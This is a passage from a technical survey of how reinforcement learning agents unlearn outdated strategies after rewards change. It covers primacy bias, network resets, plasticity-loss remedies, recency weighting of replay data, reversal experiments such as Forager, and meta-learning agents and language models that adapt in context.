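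Comparing rewards only for the same state and action, as DARLING does, avoids this mistake if the agent observes the full state. It fails in the hidden-counter version of the 20-item grid, where the agent does not. Early in training, the agent rarely collects more than ten items, so it receives +1 for almost every item it picks up. As it improves, it collects more items past the tenth, and the average reward for the same action falls even though the reward rule has not changed.

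## Methods that erase or overwrite an old strategy

After an agent detects a change in reward, it still has to get rid of its old strategy. For example, when items after the tenth become worth −1 in the 20-item grid, the strategy of collecting everything remains in the network's parameters. If the agent trains from a replay buffer, it keeps learning from old records that the fifteenth item is worth +1. The network may also have lost plasticity. A remedy can address the stored strategy, the old data or the loss of plasticity, but fixing one does not guarantee fixing the others.

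### The primacy-bias experiments

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines *primacy bias* as an agent's tendency to overfit its first experiences in a way that damages later learning. The term comes from psychology, where it refers to people's tendency to generalise from the first facts they hear and pay less attention to later ones.

The researchers first exaggerated the effect. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from a replay buffer and normally makes one update per step. In the test condition, they collected 100 data points, made 100,000 updates on them and then resumed normal training. Almost a million steps later, the agent had still not recovered.

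The researchers also tested whether bad data caused the failure, since a badly trained agent collects bad data. They trained another agent with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. A newly initialised agent given its replay buffer improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance. The failing agent therefore had good enough data but could not learn from them.

Nikishin and colleagues' remedy was to reset some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. They tried it on three agents. SPR plays Atari games, SAC controls simulated robots using body measurements, and DrQ controls them using images.

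| Agent | What they reset | Interval (steps) | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Last of 5 layers | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | Whole network | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Last 3 of 7 layers | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

Each score is the average of the middle half of the results, using each version's best settings. On the Atari scale, 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. The maximum score on the robot tasks is 1,000.

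Resets helped most when the agent made many updates per step, as the results for SAC show.

| Updates per step | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Resets did not help SAC at its usual setting of one update per step. The average score was lower with resets, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

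Performance dropped after every reset. In an easy running task, it returned to its previous level within a few thousand steps, because the agent could relearn from its replay buffer. When the researchers also emptied the buffer at each reset, DrQ had to learn almost from scratch.

### A reset agent can relearn the old strategy

Nikishin and colleagues never changed the reward, so the records in the buffer stayed correct. After a reward reversal, many of them would be false. Suppose an agent keeps every record and has received a million rewards of +1 for an action, which then starts to return −1. If the agent keeps taking this action and resets its network 200,000 steps later, five-sixths of the records still have a reward of +1, and the average is +0.67. The fresh network would learn to prefer the same action. The same would happen after a reset at any point in the first million steps after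 the reversal.

Emptying the buffer would remove the false records, but also the correct ones that make recovery fast. Local forgetting, described earlier for planning agents, deletes old records only where new ones arrive, so it might work well with resets.

### Other explanations for primacy bias

Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) report in their survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers have moved away from early overfitting as an explanation and now look for measurable changes inside the network.

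- *Inactive units* contribute little or nothing to the output. One common test divides a unit's average activation by the average for its layer and counts the unit as dormant if the result is below a threshold.
- *Weight growth* makes each update smaller relative to the weights, so the network changes more slowly. It can also make training unstable.
- *Collapsed features* are internal representations that have become too similar. If the network represents two states in almost the same way, it will struggle to assign them different values.

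One of Nikishin and colleagues' own results fits this later view. Weight decay, a standard remedy for overfitting that pulls weights towards zero, did not help the overtrained robot recover at any of the 11 strengths they tried.

It is unclear which of these changes cause the loss of plasticity and which are only symptoms. Klein and colleagues also describe a competing explanation, in which value estimates grow uncontrollably. An agent can overrate actions it has rarely tried, and because it trains partly on its own estimates, the errors can compound. One method limits this growth by rescaling the agent's features to a fixed length before it calculates values from them. With this method, agents that had overtrained on a few early samples could match agents that had not. This suggests that memorising those samples was not the main problem.

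Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate the two explanations by measuring plasticity directly. Their probe adds random offsets to a network's current predictions, trains the network to match the results for a fixed number of steps, and calculates

plasticity = (error before − error after) ÷ error before.

A score of 0.9 on the plasticity probe means the network removed 90% of the error. The experiments used SAC on three robot tasks with noisy observations or noisy actions. Plasticity fell mostly early in training, but in the hardest noisy tasks, unstable value estimates were the main cause of failure. An experimenter could run the same probe just before a reward reversal. If the network scored well but the agent kept using its old strategy after the reversal, lost plasticity would be an unlikely cause.

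### Full, partial and soft resets

A full reset erases the stored strategy and restores plasticity, but it also erases skills that the agent still needs, such as moving around the grid. A partial reset usually keeps the early layers, which extract useful features from images. For SPR, resetting only the last layer worked best, and resetting the whole network noticeably hurt performance. Klein and colleagues report that plasticity loss is concentrated in the later layers. That finding does not show where an old strategy is stored, so a partial reset could leave some of it behind.

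A *soft reset*, also known as Shrink and Perturb, mixes the current weights with freshly drawn ones:

new weights = α × current weights + (1 − α) × fresh weights.

One Atari agent multiplies its early-layer weights by an α of about 0.8 at each soft reset. Without training in between, five resets would scale the original weights to 0.8⁵, or 33%, of their value. If α is too high, the network may not regain its plasticity, and if it is too low, the agent loses what it has learned. Soft resets are safer than full resets for algorithms such as PPO, which have no replay buffer and so no stored experience to relearn from after a full reset.

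*Plasticity injection* restores the ability to learn without changing the agent's behaviour at first. It freezes the network's old output layers and adds two identical sets of new ones, only one of which can change. The value estimate becomes

old output + trainable new output − frozen new output.

Plasticity injection adds two new outputs that cancel out until training changes one of them, so the old strategy stays in place until new experience overrides it. If an agent improves substantially after an injection, lost plasticity was holding it back, so the method is also useful for diagnosis.

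### Reviving units and controlling weights

The ReDo method revives inactive units at regular intervals. It finds the units whose activation is below the threshold, draws new incoming weights for them and sets their outgoing weights to zero. A revived unit therefore has no effect on the output until training changes its outgoing weights. Continual Backpropagation instead keeps a usefulness score for each unit, updated at every training step, and replaces a small share of the units with the lowest scores.

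Both methods restore plasticity but leave the most active units alone, and those are probably the ones that produce the old strategy. The methods could also erase a useful skill, because a unit that responds only in places the agent has stopped visiting may look inactive even if the agent will need it again.

*L2 Init* pulls every weight towards its initial value, on the grounds that the initial network learned easily. It adds a penalty to the training error:

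λ × Σ (current weight − initial weight)².

To see the effect on a single weight, suppose the training error is *c*(*w* − *w*\*)², where *w*\* is the value that best fits the data and *c* measures how much the data depend on this weight. With the penalty, the weight settles at

(*cw*\* + λ*w*₀) ÷ (*c* + λ),

where *w*₀ is its initial value. If *c* is nine times λ, the weight ends up 90% of the way from *w*₀ to *w*\*. If the data no longer depend on it at all, it returns to *w*₀. L2 Init can therefore erase parts of a strategy that training no longer supports, along with useful skills that the agent has stopped practising. However, old records in a replay buffer still count as training data, so they can keep the old strategy's weights in place.

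*Layer normalisation* subtracts the mean of a layer's signals and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. This helps keep units active and limits very large updates. It protects plasticity but does not remove the old strategy or the old data. Because it is normally part of the network from the start, it does not erase skills, but it can interfere with other remedies. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that resets alone did better than resets with layer normalisation at all three levels of observation noise, but that the combination did better with noisy actions.

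### Raising the learning rate again

For common optimisers such as Adam, the *effective learning rate* is approximately the learning rate divided by the overall size of the weights. If the weights double in size, the effective rate halves. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, propose a way to raise it again, which they call re-warming:

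1. After each update, rescale each layer's weights to their initial overall size.
2. At intervals, or when a detector signals a change, raise the learning rate.
3. Lower the rate again so that the network can settle.

Large updates can overwrite the stored strategy and make the network easier to change, but they can also overwrite useful features. Training on a replay buffer full of old rewards would still reinforce the old strategy.

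On Atari games, agents that made one update for every four steps did better with repeated re-warming than with resets or a constant learning rate, and they recovered faster from re-warming than from resets. But lowering the learning rate once over the whole of training worked about as well. With more frequent updates, re-warming improved scores in several games but caused instability in others, including Seaquest. Lyle and colleagues got much more consistent gains when they stopped re-warming after 40 million frames and kept the learning rate constant after that.

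The reward did not change in any of these games. The CUSUM test, the change detector described in the previous section, was tested only on image classification. A network trained first on some of the images and then on all of them usually does worse than one trained on all of them from the start. Re-warming when CUSUM detected the new data closed this gap.

### Giving recent data more weight

Instead of deleting old records, an agent can train on them less often. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, note that after *k* episodes, the newest one makes up only 1/*k* of a buffer that keeps everything, so its influence on the network shrinks. Their method, *sample weight decay*, gives each record the weight

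max(minimum weight, 1 − age ÷ *T*)

and draws records in proportion to their weights.

In the earlier example of a full buffer with a million records, the average reward reaches zero 500,000 records after a reversal. If each record's weight instead falls linearly with age, reaching zero when the record leaves the buffer, the average reaches zero after about 293,000 records. The outdated records lose influence sooner, but so do correct records from places the agent has not visited recently.

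Wu and colleagues report gains of 13.7% to 30.1% from sample weight decay across several algorithms and sets of tasks. The largest gain was on a simulated humanoid running task, with five updates per step. When they reversed the weighting to favour old records, the agent did worse than with equal weights. Combining sample weight decay with soft resets worked better than either alone. All the tasks had fixed rewards, so the estimate of 293,000 records remains untested.

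*Reward Inflation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also favours recent data. It multiplies each new reward by a factor that grows by 2% every 100,000 steps. It leaves stored rewards unchanged, so recent rewards are larger than old ones and have more influence on the value estimates. In ordinary training, this raised the average score on 30 Atari games by 11.5%.

At this rate, the effect on old data is small. In a buffer of a million records, the newest reward has only 1.22 times the weight of the oldest. In the example above, the average would reach zero after about 475,000 new records instead of 500,000.

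### Exploring again

None of these methods guarantees that the agent will retry an abandoned action. Renewed exploration after a detected change, mentioned in the previous section, supplies new data that can correct the stored strategy. Exploration does not itself alter that strategy or restore plasticity, so existing skills remain intact at first, but later training on the new data can overwrite them.

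Resets can also increase exploration. According to Klein and colleagues, resetting quickly changes the agent's behaviour and alters which actions it overrates, so the agent tries different actions.

Exploration becomes more important when an agent favours recent data. Lee and colleagues built a slippery grid with an easily reached goal worth 0.25 and a distant one worth 1, and trained 32 agents in each condition. Without reward inflation, 19% of the agents settled on the lesser goal when random exploration declined over the first million steps, and none did when it declined over two million. With extreme inflation of 50% per 100,000 steps, 94% settled on the lesser goal under the shorter schedule and 59% under the longer one. Inflation of 1% did not increase the share under either schedule.

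### Tests with a reward reversal

Few of the results so far show whether a remedy helps an agent abandon a strategy that has become harmful. The Forager experiments by Tang and colleagues come closer to testing this. The agent collects purple and yellow mushrooms in two regions, and the rewards reverse repeatedly and without notice.

| Region and mushroom | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
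| Top, purple | +4 | −14 |
| Top, yellow | −2 | −8 |
| Bottom, purple | −8 | −2 |
| Bottom, yellow | −14 | +4 |

After the first switch, an agent that keeps collecting purple mushrooms in the top region loses 14 points for each one, where before it gained 4. The agent sees only the nearest squares, and the mushrooms look the same in both regions.

Tang and colleagues ran each agent 30 times for 10 million steps. PPO got much worse over successive switches, even though its network used layer normalisation, while DQN declined only slightly. L2 Init stopped PPO's decline, and soft resets and ordinary weight decay largely stopped it. L2 Init, ReDo and CReLU, an activation function that prevents units from dying, each improved DQN, but soft resets and weight decay did not improve it significantly. L2 Init was the only remedy that helped both algorithms.

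For DQN, the remedies mainly sped up adaptation after each switch. But an agent without memory still has to collect harmful mushrooms to discover that the rewards have changed. When Tang and colleagues gave DQN a running average of its recent rewards as an extra input, it did as well as DQN with ReDo. PPO with a recurrent memory did best, and came close to a search program that was given the location and current value of every mushroom. This agent's reward fell sharply when the researchers froze its parameters halfway through, so it was relearning after each switch as well as using its memory.

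Because the old rewards keep returning in this task, an agent that completely erases its old strategy will soon have to relearn it. If the rewards reversed once and permanently, erasing the strategy would do less harm, so the remedies might rank differently.

In a harder version of Forager, once the agent has eaten 10,000 mushrooms of one species, that species dies out and a new one with a different colour and reward replaces it. None of the learning agents lost plasticity, but within 10 million steps none did better than a program that knew the current rewards and searched only the visible area.

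Lee and colleagues tested reward inflation on a single reversal in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that normally earns reward for moving forward. After a million training steps, they switched the task to running backward, which made the old behaviour counterproductive. They trained eight agents with 2% inflation and eight without. The agents with inflation recovered faster over the first 200,000 steps after the switch, but the two groups performed similarly later. The area under the whole post-switch curve was larger with inflation (p = 0.044).

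This is modest evidence from one task, and the p-value is barely below the usual 0.05 threshold. The experiment had no group of new agents that learned only to run backward, so it does not show how much the earlier training slowed recovery. It also did not compare inflation with resets after the switch.

The reason for the faster recovery is also uncertain. The extra weight on recent rewards is probably too small to explain much of it. Lee and colleagues suggest that inflation may preserve plasticity by keeping units active, but in ordinary HalfCheetah training it reduced the share of inactive units only from 40% to 38%. Other remedies reduced this share much more without reliably improving performance, as these results for a simulated humanoid with fixed rewards show.

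| Method | Inactive units | Average score, last 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 77% | 5,826 |
| 2% reward inflation | 74% | 5,861 |
| ReDo | 35% | 5,494 |
| Periodic resets | 71% | 3,486 |
| Soft resets | 58% | 4,660 |

The score for periodic resets is low partly because it includes the recovery after each reset. Over the last 10,000 steps, the agents with resets averaged 5,351, still below the agents with no remedy. Resets may therefore hurt an agent more than its final score suggests if it has to perform well throughout a change in reward.

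### Unlearning an environment

Reinforcement unlearning is meant to protect privacy rather than to remove an outdated strategy. In *Reinforcement Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023) want the owner of an environment to be able to withdraw it from an agent's training. For example, a user of a recommendation system might ask the company to delete what the system has learned about their habits. Ye and colleagues define forgetting an environment as performing worse in it while performance in other environments stays the same.

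In their first method, the agent collects experience in the chosen environment by acting at random, and then trains to minimise the sum of two quantities:

- the size of its largest action value, averaged over states in the chosen environment
- the largest change in its action values, averaged over states elsewhere.

The first quantity pushes the agent's values in the chosen environment towards zero, and the second protects what the agent learned in other environments. The other method disrupts what the agent learned in the chosen environment by changing how actions work there and training the agent in the altered version. The researchers then test whether an observer can still infer the original environment's features from the agent's behaviour.

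An agent adapting to a new reward has to do better in the changed environment. In the 20-item grid, setting all values to zero would leave the agent indifferent both to the eleventh item, which it should avoid, and to the first ten, which are still worth +1 each.

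## Agents trained to expect reversals

The remedies described so far act on an agent after its rewards have changed. *Meta-reinforcement learning* prepares the agent in advance by training it on many tasks whose rules vary. After training, its weights stay fixed and it adapts through its memory, which may be the changing activity of a recurrent network or the history in a transformer's input. The language models discussed earlier also adapted in context, but without training for those reversals.

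### How an agent learns to adapt

With two options, a typical training episode has three steps:

1. The experimenter chooses at random which option wins more often, and clears the agent's memory.
2. On each trial, the network receives its last action and the reward that followed, then chooses again.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over the episode.

A fixed preference for one option earns only an average reward, because each option is the better one in half the episodes. Training therefore favours weights that make the network try the options, remember the outcomes and act on them. In the 20-item grid, the experimenter could vary the threshold between episodes, so that collecting everything would lose points during training.

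But if the rules change only when the memory is cleared, the agent never learns that a remembered reward can be out of date. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* lists this kind of training as one reason an agent with fixed weights might fail after a reward switch.

### Updating a belief about the better option

Suppose one option wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the agent's belief *b* that the old option is still the better one is 0.95. If the agent chooses the old option and loses, Bayes' rule changes the belief to

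*b*′ = 0.2*b* ÷ [0.2*b* + 0.8(1 − *b*)].

If no further switch is possible, one loss lowers the belief to 0.83, a second to 0.54 and a third to 0.23. The agent should therefore change options after three losses in a row.

If the options swap with probability *h* between trials, the agent also has to allow for a swap before its next choice:

*b*″ = (1 − *h*)*b*′ + *h*(1 − *b*′).

| Chance of a swap per trial | Belief after one loss | After two | After three |
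|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

With any chance of a swap above 4%, two losses are enough. The difference is much larger after a long winning run. An agent that rules out swaps becomes more and more certain as it wins. If it starts from even odds and sees 20 more wins than losses, it then needs 20 more losses than wins to return to even odds. This is the same slow unlearning as with a plain average. If the agent instead assumes a 10% chance of a swap, its belief before a choice never exceeds 0.87, so two losses in a row are always enough.

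Trained networks can approximate such calculations. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, trained recurrent networks and transformers to predict sequences of 256 zeros and ones in which the chance of a one changed at hidden points. The best networks predicted almost as well as the ideal Bayesian method on the kinds of sequences used in training. When the changes came at fixed intervals, the networks learned to anticipate them. These networks only made predictions, so they did not face the exploration trap.

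### The first recurrent agents

In 2016, RL² (Duan and colleagues) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues) established the method for reward-seeking agents. Wang and colleagues trained recurrent agents on several families of tasks. When they removed the previous reward from the agents' input, performance fell to chance.

One of their tasks had two options with win chances *p* and 1 − *p*. In some episodes *p* jumped often, and in others it jumped rarely. The agent could tell which kind of episode it was in only from its rewards. With its weights fixed, it had lower regret than standard UCB, Thompson sampling and a simple value learner with the best single step size, 0.5. When the researchers fitted a value-learning model to the agent's choices, the fitted learning rate was higher in the fast-changing episodes, so the agent had learned to discount old rewards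 sooner in those episodes. The regret comparison somewhat favours the agent, because standard UCB gives old and new rewards equal weight and this version of Thompson sampling used the same assumed rate of change in every episode.

The agents could also drop a choice after one bad outcome when that outcome was conclusive. In a task based on Harry Harlow's experiments with monkeys, the agent saw two unfamiliar images, one worth +1 and the other −1 throughout the episode. Successful agents chose the rewarded image from the second trial onwards, whichever they had picked first. Only 43% of training runs reached this level, even with the best settings and network design.

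*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a 2018 proposal by Wang and others that the brain's prefrontal cortex works in a similar way. Their model also adjusted its effective learning rate to how quickly rewards changed. The introduction cites later evidence from a reversal task, in which learning across sessions depended on changes to synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session depended on that region's ongoing activity.

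### Transformers in changing environments

More recently, researchers have trained transformers to adapt from a written history of actions and rewards, an approach called *in-context reinforcement learning*. Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, used a bandit with ten actions and multiplied every reward by cos(2π*bt*), where *t* is the round. Each time the cosine changes sign, the best action becomes the worst. The training values of *b* ranged from 0.005 to 0.02, so the rewards reversed every 25 to 100 rounds. The tests used two new values, 0.018 and 0.025, which reversed the rewards about every 28 and 20 rounds.

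Over 200 rounds, the transformer did about as well as the algorithms it was compared with, and sometimes better. Two of these, a linear form of UCB and Thompson sampling, assume fixed rewards. The others added MASTER, the restart method described earlier. Unless Chen and colleagues changed MASTER's thresholds, its tests cannot detect a change in such short runs, so none of the competing algorithms could detect a reversal. A sliding-window algorithm would have been a stronger competitor.

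Chen and colleagues also prove that a large enough transformer can imitate a learner that uses MASTER's schedule and restarts, and they derive a near-optimal regret bound from this. The bound's main term matches MASTER's, so the error in MASTER's proof probably affects it too. The bound also requires training data to grow as *T*³ ln *T*, where *T* is the number of rounds. If the constant factor is 1, that means about 42 million samples for 200 rounds, roughly a hundred times the 400,000 used in the experiment.

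Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B on Frozen Lake, a small grid game where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The model didn't see the map. In the training data, the map changed every 20 to 40 episodes, but the history carried over.

On new maps, the model's success rate rose from about 10% to 90% within 30 episodes. Part of this rise occurred because the researchers replaced most of the model's early actions with random ones, then phased these out over the first 20 episodes. In a more informative test of 50 trials, they changed the map without warning after episode 30, when the model was choosing every action itself. Its reward dropped and then recovered almost to the earlier level.

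The schedule in that test was familiar to the model, since 30 episodes is the middle of the training range. Rentschler and Roberts did not test much less frequent changes, or compare the model with one trained on maps that never changed within a history. Their model also explored poorly, and most of its failures on new maps came from repeating the same path without finding the goal.

### Replacing outdated memories

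An agent can adapt from memory only if it can replace outdated information. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tests this with the Endless T-Maze, a chain of corridors that each end in a left or right turn. A cue at the start of each corridor gives the correct turn and makes the previous cue obsolete. The agent earns +1 for a correct turn and −1 for a wrong one.

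They compared five kinds of agent. The LSTM agent uses a recurrent network with a learned *forget gate*, which controls how much of its memory it keeps at each step. FFM lets memories fade exponentially, SHM learns which parts of its memory to strengthen or weaken, and GTrXL is a transformer. The fifth agent has no memory. The table gives the share of test episodes that each agent completed, averaged over ten training runs.

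| Corridor length | Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always 5 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Always 10 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Random, 1 to 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Random, 1 to 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

FFM could remember a single cue in a corridor of random length but failed when it had to replace cues at irregular times, so its problem was replacing memories rather than keeping them. GTrXL, by contrast, did little better than guessing even with one corridor. Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute the LSTM's success to its gates. A recurrent network without gates succeeded in only a few conditions, and one with simpler gates performed worse than the LSTM on new corridor lengths.

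The maze signals every change, and the old cue is always useless, so the agent can simply overwrite its memory. The benchmark's other task, Color-Cubes, requires selective updating. The agent must find cubes of given colours while other cubes jump to new positions. With three cubes on a 5×5 grid, all five agents scored zero.

### Learning a rule shared by several tasks

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find a hidden rule that links a series of tasks. In one environment, the model plays ten rounds of guessing a number between 1 and 1,000, and after each guess it is told whether the target is higher or lower. The target always comes from the same small set, such as 592, 781 and 926. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, often restarted a binary search in every round. They kept using a strategy that works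 for a single round even though the earlier rounds supported a better one.

Telling the models the rule sometimes made them do worse. For example, in a bandit task where the rewarded option alternated, the models committed to a single option in some runs even though the prompt described the pattern.

Mittal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in two ways. *Single-task* training rewarded it for isolated rounds, while *cross-task* training rewarded its total score over ten linked rounds. In number guessing, the model's total score was 2.23 before training, 3.36 after single-task training and 5.78 after cross-task training. Across six environments, cross-task training beat single-task training by 39% on average.

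The advantage shrank as the tests became less familiar. With new hidden rules in familiar environments, cross-task training was still 26% better on average, although it did slightly worse in one of the six. In four tests on environments left out of training, it beat the untrained model by an average of 14%.

To find out what the model had learned, the researchers had one trained model play the first rounds of number guessing and another continue from its history. Replacing the second player with the cross-task model raised the remaining reward by 13% to 30%, compared with 0.7% to 17% for replacing the first. Cross-task training had therefore improved how the model used evidence more than how it gathered it.

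In these experiments, the hidden rule stays the same throughout a series, so the model learns to adopt a shared rule but gets no practice at dropping one that has stopped working. Changing the set of targets after the fifth round would test whether the model can drop a rule.

### When the expectation of change is wrong

An agent trained on reversals can over-generalise by expecting them where there are none. For example, if the options never swap, the Bayesian agent that assumes a 10% chance of a swap per trial still chooses the worse one on about 9% of trials, because a few unlucky losses are enough to make it switch. It misses about 5 wins per 100 trials as a result. An agent that rules out swaps makes almost no such mistakes, but if the options do swap after 100 trials, it takes about 100 more to change its choice and misses about 60 wins, while the agent that expects swaps changes after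 about three trials.

Genewein and colleagues observed this kind of error in a recurrent network trained on 256-step sequences, half of which had a change at the midpoint, step 128. When they gave it a 512-step sequence with no changes, its predictions stayed good overall, but its largest errors came around steps 128 and 384, where it apparently predicted a change. In 512-step sequences that did change at step 256, the networks made the opposite error and gave the change too low a probability, since no training sequence had continued past that point.

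Agents can over-generalise other assumptions about rewards. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on pairs of options whose win chances always added up to 100%, so a loss on one option was evidence for the other. On pairs with unrelated win chances, where both options can be poor, these agents did worse than agents trained on that kind of pair.

Other tests that changed the frequency of switches had better results:

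- The faster of the two new reversal rates in Chen and colleagues' bandit was 25% above the highest training rate, and the transformer still performed well.
- In the Endless T-Maze, LSTM agents trained with random corridor lengths coped with more or fewer cue changes than in training. They succeeded only partly when the maximum corridor length doubled from 5 to 10.
- In *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents trained with one partner per episode adapted when the partner changed several times within a test episode. Training without switches therefore doesn't always make an agent rigid.

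These three tests mostly made changes more frequent. None of them trained reward-seeking agents on frequent reversals and then measured how often they abandoned the better option in a stable task. An experimenter could do this by training separate agents with a 0%, 1% or 10% chance of a swap on each trial, then testing each agent at all three rates. The Bayesian calculation gives the best possible score for each training rate, so the experimenter could tell whether an agent that switches too often has learned its training tasks well or badly.
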